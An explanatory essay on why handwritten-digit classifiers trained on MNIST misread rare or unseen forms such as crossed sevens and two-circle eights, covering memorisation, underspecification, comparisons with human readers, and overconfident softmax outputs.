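*Hello Deep Learning*, an online tutorial, describes a gap of this kind that its author, a programmer, discovered by accident. The author's convolutional network kept failing on the letter h in a photograph of the author's own handwriting. The programmer at first blamed sloppy writing, then looked through the training images and found that they did not include the h that many Europeans write. When the programmer switched to the other kind of h for the test photograph, the network read most of the letters but still got a few wrong, including a t in a form that was uncommon in the training set.

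## Why training neglects rare ways of writing a digit

The tutorial's network misread an h written in a way that was missing from its training images and a t written in a way that was uncommon in them. The network can learn a rare form from its few examples, but fitting them lowers the overall training error only slightly. How it reads a form with no training examples depends on what it learned from other shapes and partly on chance. The test score can stay high in both cases.

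### How much each form counts in a test score

A classifier's overall error is a weighted average of its errors on the separate forms. If form s makes up a share p(s) of all digits, and the classifier misreads a fraction R(s) of the digits in that form, then the overall error is

R = Σ p(s) × R(s),

where the sum runs over every form of every digit. Training and test images from the same source have the same shares, apart from chance. A new group of writers has different shares, so the overall error changes even if the classifier reads each form exactly as well as before.

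In an invented example, 30 of 60,000 training digits, or 0.05%, are snowman eights. The test set has the same share, and the classifier misreads every one, which adds only 0.05 percentage points to its error, too little to notice. Another group of writers draws a fifth of its eights this way. If a tenth of the group's digits are eights, 2% of its digits are snowman eights, and the same fault adds 2 percentage points to the error.

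The formula also limits the error on any one form. No term in the sum can exceed the total, so R(s) is at most R / p(s). With an overall error of 0.5%, a form that makes up 5% of the test digits can have an error of at most 10%. For a form that makes up 0.5%, the limit is 100%. A classifier that scores 99.5% can therefore misread every eight drawn in a particular way, if fewer than one eight in twenty is drawn that way.

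Real populations differ in more than how often they use each form. New writers may also use different pens or slant their digits differently, which changes R(s) too.

### Why a few examples have little effect on the weights

Training minimises the average loss, which gives every image the same weight, so each way of writing a digit counts in proportion to its share of the images, as it does in the test score. The small network in the whale paper trained on batches of 50 images. If its training set contained 30 snowman eights, one would appear in about one batch in forty. Over the whole training, snowman eights would account for about 500 of the million images processed.

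An image's effect on the weights also depends on how badly the network reads it. With the cross-entropy loss, the push to raise the correct digit's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that digit. At the start of training, p is about 0.1 for every image, so each one pushes with a strength of about 0.9. If the training set has 5,970 ordinary eights and 30 snowman eights, the ordinary ones together push about 200 times as hard.

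The balance can reverse later. Suppose the network now gives ordinary eights a probability of 0.999 and snowman eights still only 0.1. The combined push is about 6 from the ordinary eights and 27 from the snowman eights. A network that trains for long enough can therefore turn to the rare images after it has dealt with the common ones. But training programs often reduce the size of their steps towards the end, or stop early, and many also penalise large weights. With such a penalty, as Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues set out in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024), training minimises

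(1/n) × Σ loss(i) + (λ/2) × ‖w‖²,

where n is the number of training images, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty, known as weight decay. If the network gives all 30 snowman eights a probability of 0.01, each has a loss of 4.6. Learning to read them perfectly would lower the average loss by 30 × 4.6 / 60,000, or 0.0023. If the necessary changes to the weights raise the penalty by more than that, training does better, by its own measure, to leave the snowman eights misread. The same improvement on the 5,970 ordinary eights would be worth 0.46.

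*No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) describes an experiment with this structure. It sorts MNIST into two classes, digits below five and digits from five up, and keeps only 5% of the eights. The network never has to tell an eight from a seven, so the eights become a rare subgroup of the second class, much as snowman eights are a rare subgroup of the eights. Removing most of the eights made it much harder to get good accuracy on every digit. The remaining images were ordinary MNIST digits, so neither new writers nor different image preparation can explain the difficulty.

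In 1992, the error of Kodak's system fell when the company increased the number of crossed sevens in the training data, although they still made up only 1.3% of it.

### Why stored examples can help

Grother described the problem in 1993, using crossed sevens to illustrate it. In a multilayer perceptron, a network of fully connected layers, the weights represent a pattern only weakly if the training set contains few examples of it, so the network reads new examples poorly. Nearest-neighbour methods, such as Grother's own classifier, avoid this because a stored crossed seven stays in the collection however many plain sevens are stored with it.

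Grother offered this as a general observation and did not measure it on crossed sevens. As support, the report notes that NIST's nearest-neighbour classifiers clearly outperformed its multilayer networks when both used the same features, but that comparison covers all digits together. Convolutional networks have since overtaken nearest-neighbour methods on MNIST, but that result is also an average and does not show which method is better on rare forms.

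Nearest-neighbour methods can also lose a rare form before they compare any images. Grother's classifier reduced each image to the 48 strongest patterns of variation, and a detail found in few images contributes little variation. If pixels are coded as +1 for ink and −1 for paper, a pixel with ink in a fraction q of the images has variance 4q(1 − q), which is 1 when half the images have ink there and 0.002 when 30 of 60,000 do. If the tip of a long crossbar lies on a pixel that so rarely has ink, the compression will probably discard the tip.

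Storing every training digit doesn't give a classifier examples of shapes missing from the training set. Grother's classifier stored them all and still did much worse on the students' digits after training on the census staff's.

### Learning a form from a single example

Today's networks usually have far more weights than training images and can fit almost every one of those images, including odd and mislabelled ones. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that memorising such exceptions can be necessary for good accuracy. Textbooks had long treated it as a fault, since a network that does so might do worse on new data.

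In this argument, each class is a mixture of subgroups, a few common and many rare. Statisticians call a distribution with many rare subgroups long-tailed. The handwritten 1s in MNIST have such subgroups, for instance, and *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning* (2019) shows several clusters of uncommon 1s that a computer search found.

In a training set of n images, some subgroups will appear exactly once. A single strange image may come from a subgroup with a frequency of about 1/n, in which case the test data probably contain similar images and learning its label will help. It may also be an outlier that will never recur, in which case learning its label is useless. One image isn't enough to tell which. An algorithm that ignores all such images loses accuracy on the useful ones. If there are many rare subgroups, the total loss is large enough that the best strategy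 is to memorise all the strange images, including the useless ones.

Feldman defines the memorisation of a training image x with label y as the probability that a network trained on the full set labels x as y, minus the probability that one trained without x does. A plain seven scores near zero because the network can learn to read it from the other sevens. A seven unlike all the others can score close to one.

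How much accuracy a classifier loses by not memorising depends on how long the tail of rare subgroups is. Feldman worked out a case with 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 training images, where the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the training images are then the only example of their subgroup. With ten equally common classes, the best possible algorithm has an error of about 15%, and an algorithm that fails to fit these single examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

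For digits, Feldman cites an experiment with differential privacy, a training technique that limits how much any single image can affect the network. A network trained this way scored 98% on MNIST, compared with 99.2% for the same network trained normally. This fits the argument, but the technique also adds random noise to training, which can lower accuracy on common forms too.

Feldman's model samples each image independently, whereas every MNIST writer supplied several copies of each digit. A form that only one writer used therefore usually appears more than once, but always with that person's pen and habits.

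### Testing the argument on MNIST

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for individual training images that help a network read individual test images. They trained 4,000 networks on MNIST, each on a random 70% of the 60,000 training images, so about 2,800 networks trained with any given image and about 1,200 without it. Removing one image at a time and retraining would have taken many more networks, because training is partly random and each of the 60,000 removals would need many repetitions.

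Comparing these two groups of networks gives an estimate of both memorisation and influence. If 95% of the networks trained with a certain unusual seven read it correctly, but only 20% of those trained without it do, its memorisation score is 0.75. If 90% of the first group and 60% of the second correctly read a particular seven from the test set, the training seven has an influence of 0.30 on that test image. Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs of training and test images with the same label in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

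They found 35 such pairs in MNIST, involving 33 different test digits, or 0.33% of the test set. For 31 of the 33, only one training digit had an influence above the threshold. Different people wrote MNIST's training and test digits, so in some cases, training on one person's unusual digit taught the networks to read another person's.

The effect on the MNIST score is small but not negligible. If every pair had an influence of exactly 0.15, removing the training digits would cause about five more test errors, and the upper limit is 33. The best published ensembles make about ten errors in total.

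Feldman and Zhang included MNIST mainly as a contrast. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, they found 1,015 pairs involving 8.9% of the test images. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered accuracy on the affected test images from 72% to 45%. They attributed the difference between the two collections to MNIST's low variety and many examples per class. But the low variety is a property of the collection. MNIST's test digits come from the same two groups of writers as its training digits, so this kind of experiment can't measure how much a network would gain from examples of forms that neither group used.

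### When memorising an example does not help

Feldman's argument assumes that once a network has learned one member of a subgroup, it will probably read the other members correctly. Feldman calls this coupling. The 35 pairs show that coupling sometimes holds for digits, but it can fail.

Bayat and colleagues constructed data in which each example had a misleading feature and a reliable one. The misleading feature matched the correct label in 90% of the training data and was unrelated to it in the test data. The reliable feature always matched the correct label but was slower to learn. In one version of the data, these were the only features. The model learned the misleading feature first, failed on the 10% of training examples that were exceptions to it, and then had to learn the reliable feature to fit them. In another version, each example also had its own random details. The model used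 those details to memorise the exceptions, reached zero training loss without learning the reliable feature, and misclassified new exceptions.

Similarly, a network could fit 30 snowman eights by the accidental wobbles in each one and then misread the next. Perfect accuracy on the training images is therefore not evidence that a network has learned a rare form. Testing that requires examples by other writers. However, Bayat and colleagues did not test handwriting, and MNIST images have fewer accidental details than photographs because their backgrounds are blank.

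More recent work supports the value of memorisation under certain conditions. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) trained networks to predict the sum of the labels of three images shown together. Most of the images were MNIST digits. Ten were characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten letters from many alphabets, to which they assigned the values 0 to 9. Each of these characters appeared only once in training. They tested the networks on inputs that contained two of these characters, a combination the networks had never seen.

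Three of the networks processed each image separately before adding up the results. Without weight decay, they memorised the training data and had test losses between 0.14 and 0.18. Strong weight decay kept them from memorising the rare characters, and their test losses rose to between 0.64 and 2.87. This barely showed in their training losses, which stayed below 0.06. A fourth network, which mixed the three images together from its first layer, had a loss of about 23 with or without weight decay. So memorising the characters helped only when the network's design let it use each one separately.

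The test reused the same ten drawings of the Omniglot characters, so it measured whether the networks could recall an image in a new combination. This is easier than recognising the same character in another person's handwriting. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this research, also says it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets.

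### Forms that never appear in training

A form that is absent from both the training and the test data has a share of zero, so it adds nothing to the overall error. The classifier's score will be the same whether it reads every such digit correctly or none of them. Giving more weight to certain training images can help with rare forms, but it can't help here because there are no images of the form to weight.

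The simplest kind of classifier shows how chance comes in. It computes the score for each digit as a weighted sum of the pixels. For each training image, the change to the weight that connects pixel i to digit k is proportional to

(p(k) − y(k)) × x(i),

where x(i) is the brightness of the pixel and y(k) is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. If pixel i is blank in every training image, x(i) is always zero and training never adjusts the weight. Without weight decay, it keeps the random value it had at the start. When a new writer's stroke reaches that pixel, this random number becomes part of the score.

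Most of the pixels that a seven's crossbar covers have ink in some training images, because fours and eights use them too. But the training data may not include a crossbar combined with the top and stem of a seven. In a larger network, the final scores depend on units that respond to combinations of strokes. If no training image activates a unit, the weights leading out of it also keep their random starting values.

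D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied this on a larger scale in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on data like the training data. The procedure doesn't favour networks that also do well on other kinds of data, so whether it produces one depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the images.

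Fifty networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, differed only in their random seed. Their accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The networks were also tested on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. Two networks gave different answers for 51% of these images on average, compared with 25% for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Some increase was to be expected, because the networks made many more errors on ObjectNet and two networks can give different wrong answers for the same image.

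Another of their experiments is closer to the case where a way of writing a digit is absent from the training data. They trained ten networks to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, again with different random starting weights, and tested them on pictures from a type of camera not used in training. Accuracy varied more between networks on the new camera than on the standard test. Two of the networks behaved almost identically on the four familiar cameras but differed markedly on the new one.

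Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, found a similar effect on MNIST. They trained ten networks with different seeds and stopped each once it reached 99.4% on the test set, so their scores were nearly equal. They used a program to try to prove, for each of 100 test digits, that no tiny change to the pixels could alter the network's answer. It succeeded for 54 digits on average, with a standard deviation of 29 between networks. When Le and Cao split the digits into two halves, the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, so the differences were real properties of the networks. The program had a five-minute limit per image, so a missing proof doesn't mean that a harmful change exists. A tiny change to the pixels is also not the same as an unfamiliar form, but the experiment shows that digit networks with almost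 the same score can differ greatly in something the score doesn't measure.

Choosing the network with the highest test score doesn't solve the problem. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), networks trained on another image task averaged 94.42%, and some random seeds produced networks that exceeded 95%. But networks that scored high on one set of test images did not tend to score high on another. Le and Cao put the correlation between the two scores at 3.1%. Small differences between seeds on familiar data are mostly luck, so they are a poor guide to how the networks will read unfamiliar ways of writing a digit.

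*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) calls the evidence for underspecification in image recognition "nuanced". It compares many models and finds that those with higher accuracy on ordinary test images usually have higher accuracy on unfamiliar ones too, in a fairly predictable way. ObjectNet is one example of this pattern. The paper does accept that the retina networks were underspecified.

The two findings are compatible because average accuracy can be predictable even when individual answers are not. The 50 networks that D'Amour and colleagues studied had almost the same overall accuracy on ObjectNet, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, but any two disagreed on half the images. Average accuracy over many kinds of unfamiliar handwriting could be just as stable and still be of little use for predicting how a particular network reads crossed sevens.

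D'Amour and colleagues' approach also suggests a way to investigate why a network misreads a digit. One could train ten networks with different random seeds and show them all the same crossed sevens. If they all gave the same wrong answer, the cause would be something in the training data or the network's design. If their answers differed, the way a network read crossed sevens would depend largely on its seed.

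## What people recognise in a digit and what a network relies on

If ten networks with different random seeds all misread an eight that people read at once, the networks are probably using different evidence from the people. People may be relying on how the loops are arranged. An eight made of two stacked circles takes different pen movements from the usual single-stroke eight, but the finished shape is almost the same, with two closed loops, one above the other, and a narrow waist where they meet. No other digit normally has this arrangement, so a reader who relies on it can ignore the slant, the sizes of the circles and even a small gap between them.

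Experiments with unfamiliar alphabets support this explanation. Their results are easier to judge if we know how well people read ordinary digits without context.

### How accurately people read single digits

*OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters* (Geist and Wilkinson, 1992) compared the systems at the Census conference with a human reader. Geist read the first 10,000 of the students' digits under the same conditions as the machines and entered a question mark for any digit that looked ambiguous.

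That happened 122 times. Geist gave a definite answer for the other 9,878 digits, and about 35 of those answers (0.35%) didn't match the label. As a rough measure of legibility, then, almost 99% of the students' digits were clear to this reader.

If the question marks count as errors, the human error rate is 1.57%, practically the same as the best machine's 1.56%. But some guesses would have been right. Geist and Wilkinson calculated that guessing at random would have lowered the human rate to 1.45%, and that tossing a coin between the two most likely digits might have lowered it to 0.96%. When the machines could also set aside the 1.22% of digits they were least confident about, even the best had more than four times Geist's error rate on the rest. One reader is a small sample, but Geist and Wilkinson thought such a large gap was unlikely to be due to chance.

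Networks have since passed this standard on familiar writing. Half of the 10,000 MNIST test digits come from the same group of students, and Byerly's ensemble misread only 13 of the 10,000. If people still read digits better than networks do, it must be on less familiar handwriting.

Wilson, Geist and colleagues (1996) observed in *Design, Integration, and Evaluation of Form-Based Handprint and OCR Systems* that the last few percent of machine errors usually involved ambiguous or rare forms, which people also found hard. They said people have a range of skills for such cases, from quick, almost automatic recognition to slow reasoning. A standard convolutional network, by contrast, performs the same calculation on every image, however odd.

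Some handwritten shapes could be more than one digit, and no reader can tell which from the shape alone. When Wilkinson and colleagues described how NIST checked its labels, they drew four such shapes that together covered all ten digits: one could be a 1 or a 7, another a 3 or a 5, another a 4 or a 9, and the last a 0, 2, 6 or 8. They concluded that a machine's accuracy on a set of characters means nothing until people have read the same images without context.

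### Learning a character from one example

The main evidence that people recognise characters by their strokes comes from letters. In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) tested how well people and programs recognise a character after a single example. Lake and colleagues used Omniglot, their collection of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets. To build it, they asked people online to copy printed characters with a mouse or similar device, and recorded the path of every stroke and the finished image.

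In each trial, a participant saw one image of a new character and had to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet. Guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. Forty people averaged a 4.5% error rate across ten alphabets, and they could probably have done better, since they answered quickly and earned nothing extra for accuracy.

Lake and colleagues' own program, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), treats a character as a set of instructions for drawing it. The instructions fix the number of strokes, the short movements that make up each stroke, and where each stroke begins. It may begin at the start or end of an earlier stroke, somewhere along one, or in a place of its own. The program assigns a probability to every set of instructions ψ, to every slightly unsteady way θ of carrying them out, and to every image I that could result:

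P(ψ, θ, I) = P(ψ) × P(θ | ψ) × P(I | θ).

Given one example, BPL searches for instructions that explain it well. It then adjusts the strokes to fit each of the 20 candidates and picks the candidate that the instructions explain best.

Lake and colleagues trained BPL and several neural networks on other alphabets before the test. One was an ordinary convolutional network. Another was a Siamese network, which passes two images through identical copies of the same network and compares the results. These were the error rates:

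| Program | Trained on 30 alphabets | Trained on five alphabets (two different sets) |
|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.3% and 4.0% |
| Siamese network | 8.0% | not reported |
| Convolutional network | 13.5% | 24.0% and 22.3% |

A simple measure of the distance between the ink in two centred images had a far higher error, 38.8%. Two drawings of the same character can overlap poorly, so comparing their pixels is a bad substitute for comparing their parts.

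The parts matter to BPL's success. Its error rose to 14.0% when Lake and colleagues allowed it only one continuous stroke per character, and was 11.0% when they removed what it had learned about how drawings of the same character vary.

BPL, a program that uses strokes, made about as few errors as people, but this doesn't prove that people use strokes. Another of the experiments gives more direct evidence that people know about strokes. Participants watched pairs of films, one of a person and one of BPL drawing the same character, and tried to pick out the program. They were right 59% of the time, and 71% of the time when BPL's stroke order and direction were random. People evidently notice unusual pen movements, although they may not use this knowledge when they read.

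Later networks did well on this test without any explicit knowledge of strokes. *The Omniglot challenge*, a review by Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), lists one that repeatedly compares parts of two images and has an error of 1.5%. Its developers quadrupled the number of training characters by counting rotated copies as new ones, and they also stretched and shifted the images at random. With only five alphabets and no such additions, another successful type of network had an error of about 30%, compared with 4% for BPL. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) repeats the argument that deep networks had not reached the human level on this test without heavy use of altered training images. Knowledge of strokes therefore greatly reduces the number of characters a program needs to learn from.

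BPL's design also suggests how a reader could match the two kinds of eight. Several sets of drawing instructions can produce the same image. A writer can draw an ordinary eight in a single stroke, or draw one loop and then a second that starts where the first ends. The second method also describes a two-circle eight. BPL gives a high score whenever at least one set of instructions explains both images, so it could recognise them as the same character even though different pen movements produced them. This is an inference from how the program works, not the result of a test on eights.

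### How a network can succeed with less

A classifier doesn't have to find two loops to separate eights from zeros. Suppose it uses only three features. Let w be 1 if there is ink at the waist, in the middle of the image, and 0 if there is none. Let l and r record in the same way whether there is ink on the left and right sides. The scores are

score for eight = 3w + l + r − 2

score for zero = −3w + l + r + 1.

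A typical eight has ink in all three places. It scores 3 for eight and 0 for zero, so the classifier gets it right. A typical zero has ink only at the sides, and scores 0 for eight and 3 for zero. If all the eights and zeros in the training and test sets look like these, the classifier never makes a mistake.

An eight whose two circles leave a small gap between them has ink on both sides but none at the waist. It scores 0 for eight and 3 for zero, so the classifier reads it as a zero. The score for eight minus the score for zero is 6w − 3, which depends only on the waist because the sides count equally for both digits and cancel out.

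Changing the weights would not help, because the gapped eight and the zero have exactly the same three features. The classifier would need another feature, such as whether the sides curve inwards halfway down. But training on ordinary eights and zeros is unlikely to produce one, since the waist already separates them.

A feature that responds only to ink in the middle of the image would also miss the waist of some eights whose circles touch. In an eight 20 pixels tall, with an upper circle of 6 pixels and a lower one of 14, the circles touch 6 pixels from the top. The middle of the image is 4 pixels lower, inside the lower circle, where there is no ink.

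This example is invented. Real networks use many more features, and pooling makes those features less dependent on exact position, so most networks probably wouldn't misread an eight over a few missing pixels. The explanation is easy to check for a given network by filling the gap in a misread eight to see whether the answer changes, then erasing the waist of an ordinary eight to see whether the network classifies it as a zero.

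Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) tested the same principle experimentally in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They added a single pixel to each MNIST training image, whose position indicated the digit. A standard network trained on these images made no errors on them. When the pixel was left out of the test images, the network misread 73.8% of them, although they were ordinary MNIST digits. In a second version, the background texture indicated the digit during training but was random during testing. The error rate was 87.8%, close to the 90% expected from guessing.

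Jacobsen and colleagues blamed the cross-entropy loss. Once the network uses the extra pixel to give the correct digit a probability near 1, the loss is close to zero, and learning the digit's shape can't reduce it much further.

They also examined a network trained on ordinary MNIST images. They designed it to convert each image into an equally long list of numbers without losing anything, so that they could run it backwards and recover the image. Ten of the numbers are the scores for the digits. The others have no effect on the answer. If s stands for the scores and n for the other numbers, the information that the image x carries about its label y is

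I(y; x) = I(y; s) + I(y; n | s).

The last term measures how much information n adds about the label once the scores are known. If the scores determine the label on the training data, this term is zero, even when n alone is also enough to identify the digit. A second classifier that used only n identified the digits more accurately than the original did from the scores.

Jacobsen and colleagues then combined the ten scores for one digit with the remaining numbers for another and ran the network backwards. The resulting images looked like the second digit, but the network gave them exactly the same scores as the first. The digit's visible shape was therefore stored in numbers that didn't affect the network's answer.

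To fix this, they changed the training to penalise any information about the label that n contained. In the experiment with the extra pixel, this reduced the reversible network's error from 57.1% to 34.7%, which is still far too high for practical use. The two experiments show that a network can do well on its training data without using most of what a person would look at. They do not show which features an ordinary network uses for eights, because MNIST has no pixel that gives away the answer and no writer produced the recombined images.

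### Images that people and networks read differently

People and networks agree on nearly all MNIST digits, so those digits reveal little about how their methods differ. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) therefore created images on which two models disagree. For each pair of nine models trained on MNIST, they altered random noise step by step until, for example, one model detected a seven but no three and the other a three but no seven. At least one model had to be wrong. Thirty people then looked at 720 of these images and 100 ordinary MNIST digits, and rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present.

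Most of the models were discriminative, meaning that they were trained only to tell the digits apart. Others were generative and had also learned what images of each digit look like. The most elaborate of these had a separate network for each digit. Each network scored how well the image fit its digit, and the model's answer was the digit with the best score.

When both models in a pair were discriminative, the images were usually meaningless to people. One discriminative model still detected digits in these images even though its training data included varied non-digit images. When one model was discriminative and the other generative, people almost always saw the digit that the generative model had detected. The generative model with a network for each digit predicted people's ratings best overall. Ten small discriminative networks, one for each digit, brought no such improvement, so having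 ten networks does not alone explain the result.

But on the 100 ordinary digits, discriminative models predicted people's ratings better than the generative ones did. Every model predicted a person's ratings worse than the average of the other participants' ratings did, so even the best one was missing something that people have in common. The artificial images are also much stranger than any crossed seven, so the results don't measure how often these models would misread real handwriting.

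In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed that changing every pixel of an MNIST image slightly can turn one digit into another for human readers. Researchers often train networks to keep their answer under such changes, on the assumption that the digit stays the same. Changing 20 pixels was enough to turn a three into a five. The team made these images by finding a similar digit of another class, aligning it with the original and copying over some of the differences. They counted an attempt as a success if at least about 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new digit.

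Researchers tested a network that was mathematically guaranteed, for 87% of the MNIST test digits, to keep the same answer if no pixel changed by more than 40% of the full range. On images that they had altered by hand within this limit, the network agreed with people only 12% of the time. It kept to the old digit, as guaranteed, while people read the new one. A small change in the pixels can change the strokes enough to make a different digit, whereas adding a crossbar to a seven alters many pixels but leaves it a seven.

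Networks also differ from people in which digits they are uncertain about. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated almost 20,000 images that lay between two digits for one network or that two networks classified differently, and collected 116,715 answers about them from 246 people. For one standard network, they compared how widely it spread its probabilities across the digits for each image with how much people disagreed about that image. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.08. After they trained the network further on a mixture of MNIST and the people's answers, the correlation rose to 0.74.

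The low starting figure applies to images that Wei and colleagues designed to confuse networks, so the figure may be higher for ordinary handwriting. The improvement suggests that the network could learn which shapes people find ambiguous. It couldn't have learned this from MNIST, which gives each image a single label even when some readers would disagree with it.

### Models that infer the strokes

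BPL needs recordings of pen strokes for training, which MNIST doesn't have. It is also slow, because to read an image it thins the lines to one pixel wide, traces many possible pen paths through them, and refines the most promising ones. *Drawing out of Distribution with Neuro-Symbolic Generative Models* (Liang, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2022) presents a faster model, DooD, that learns to find strokes from images alone.

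DooD redraws an image one stroke at a time. A neural network selects a region of the image and fits a smooth curve to a line there. The program draws the curve, subtracts the drawing so far from the original, and passes what is left back to the network. These steps repeat until the network signals a stop or has used six strokes. Training rewards accurate copies, so nobody has to label the strokes.

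DooD, a model that draws with curves, was trained only on MNIST, but in Liang and colleagues' examples it redrew Japanese characters, letters from many alphabets and simple sketches nearly perfectly. An earlier model that builds images from parts, but without explicit curves, often left out strokes or blurred them. When Liang and colleagues replaced DooD's curves with an ordinary network that produced pixels, the altered model turned one unfamiliar character into a nine. A model that draws curves can apply those it learned from digits to new shapes, while one that has learned whole patterns of pixels may produce the nearest familiar digit.

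Even so, MNIST was one of the two worst of the five collections to train on for reading the others, possibly because its digits vary so little. Recognition was also much weaker than copying. On the one-shot test with 20 characters, DooD had an error rate of 26.5%, compared with 3.3% for BPL and 5.7% for a more recent program that also learned from recorded strokes. Both of those programs also compared images in a more elaborate way, so DooD's lack of stroke recordings may not account for the whole difference.

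Copying a digit well is also only the first step in reading it. DooD might redraw a gapped eight as two neat circles, but a classifier still has to connect those circles with the label "eight", and it could fail if it learned only from single-stroke eights. DooD's advantage over an ordinary network is that a person can see from the strokes whether the model redrew the digit wrongly or redrew it correctly and gave it the wrong label.

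### People have practice too

These comparisons may be unfair to the networks, because people's apparently better method of reading may partly be the result of wider experience. An adult has spent years reading different people's handwriting, printed numerals and the digits on clocks and signs, and has probably often drawn one circle on top of another. A network trained on MNIST has learned from the digits of only 539 people. Lake and colleagues themselves stressed in their 2019 review that people never learn new characters from scratch.

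The one-shot experiments don't remove this objection, because they gave people an example of each new character before asking them to find it again. Someone seeing a crossed seven for the first time has no such example and has to identify it by its resemblance to familiar digits. The 4.5% error therefore shows how much people can learn from one example, but it is weak evidence of how well they read a form they have never seen.

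People can also struggle with unfamiliar national forms, such as a one with a long upstroke. Experience may affect how individuals read the same ambiguous digit. When Wei and colleagues trained a separate version of their network on each person's answers, its predictions improved for 241 of the 246 participants, so people disagreed at least partly because of consistent personal habits.

But the networks' lack of experience doesn't explain everything. The network in the extra-pixel experiment trained on 60,000 clearly drawn digits and still failed to use their shapes. More varied handwriting would not necessarily have changed that as long as the pixel indicated the correct digit. To separate the effect of experience from that of method, an experimenter would have to show people and networks digit forms that are new to both. That would rule out crossed sevens for most European readers and snowman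 eights for anyone whose classmates drew them.

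## Why a misread digit can come with high confidence

A standard digit classifier has no output for "unfamiliar" or "not a digit". Its last step, the softmax, calculates each digit's probability by dividing exp(z(k)), where z(k) is that digit's score, by the sum of all ten such terms. The ten probabilities always add up to 1, so the highest, which is reported as the classifier's confidence, can never fall below 10%. *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles*, a 2023 interactive article from Google PAIR, gives the example of a shoe classified as a 2 with 100% confidence.

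### How large scores produce high confidence

With two classes, the confidence depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 2 and 0 give the first class a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 88%. Scores of 6 and 0 give it 99.75%. Tripling the scores cuts the second class's probability from 12% to 0.25% without adding any evidence about the image. Scores of −4 and −10 also give the first class 99.75%, although two such low scores might mean that the image resembles neither class.

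Training encourages large scores. If the first class is correct, tripling the scores lowers the cross-entropy loss from 0.127 to 0.0025. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can easily reduce the loss further by increasing the scores. Weight decay limits this growth but doesn't stop it.

The invented classifier that told eights from zeros by the ink at the waist can make an error with high confidence. It gives an eight with a gap at the waist the same scores as an ordinary zero, 3 for "zero" and 0 for "eight", so it calls the eight a zero with 95% confidence. If training doubled all the weights, the confidence would rise to 99.75%.

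### What happens far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common type of network, one that uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), can classify inputs unlike anything in its training set with almost complete confidence. ReLUs pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

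Such a network divides the space of all possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within a region, the score for digit k is simply a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, v(k)·x + a(k). Now multiply every pixel of an image x by a growing number α. A straight line can't leave a flat-sided region of this kind and come back, so from some point on the image stays in one region. There the score is

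z(k) = α × v(k)·x + a(k),

and the gap between the highest score and any other eventually grows in proportion to α. The confidence therefore approaches 100%. The proof requires that no two digits have identical weights in the region, which is almost always true of a trained network.

The theorem does not explain why a network misreads a crossed seven. Pixel values have a maximum, as Hein and colleagues point out, so nobody can brighten an image indefinitely. The crossed seven is also close to the training data, since a crossbar 8 pixels long and 2 pixels thick changes at most 16 of the 784 pixels in a plain seven.

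High confidence also occurs within the permitted range of pixel values. Hein and colleagues took images of random noise, scaled up the pixel values until an MNIST-trained network was 99.9% confident, and then reduced any values above the permitted maximum to that maximum. The network was still more than 95% confident about 98.7% of the images. In a separate test on unscaled images, its average confidence was 46% on smoothed noise, 65% on pictures of clothing, 82% on handwritten letters and 99% on MNIST digits. For unfamiliar handwriting, this result matters more than the theorem because it suggests that the network is highly confident about images that resemble digits, even when they show something else.

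### Confidence on digits from a new source

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90 of every 100 answers given with 90% confidence are correct. To measure calibration error, researchers group the answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. If 80 of 100 answers given with 95% confidence are correct, that group's gap is 15 percentage points.

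The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by the same number T before the softmax. With T = 3, scores of 6 and 0 become 2 and 0, and the confidence falls from 99.75% to 88%, but the answer stays the same. Developers choose T using labelled images kept out of training, but these normally come from the same source as the training images.

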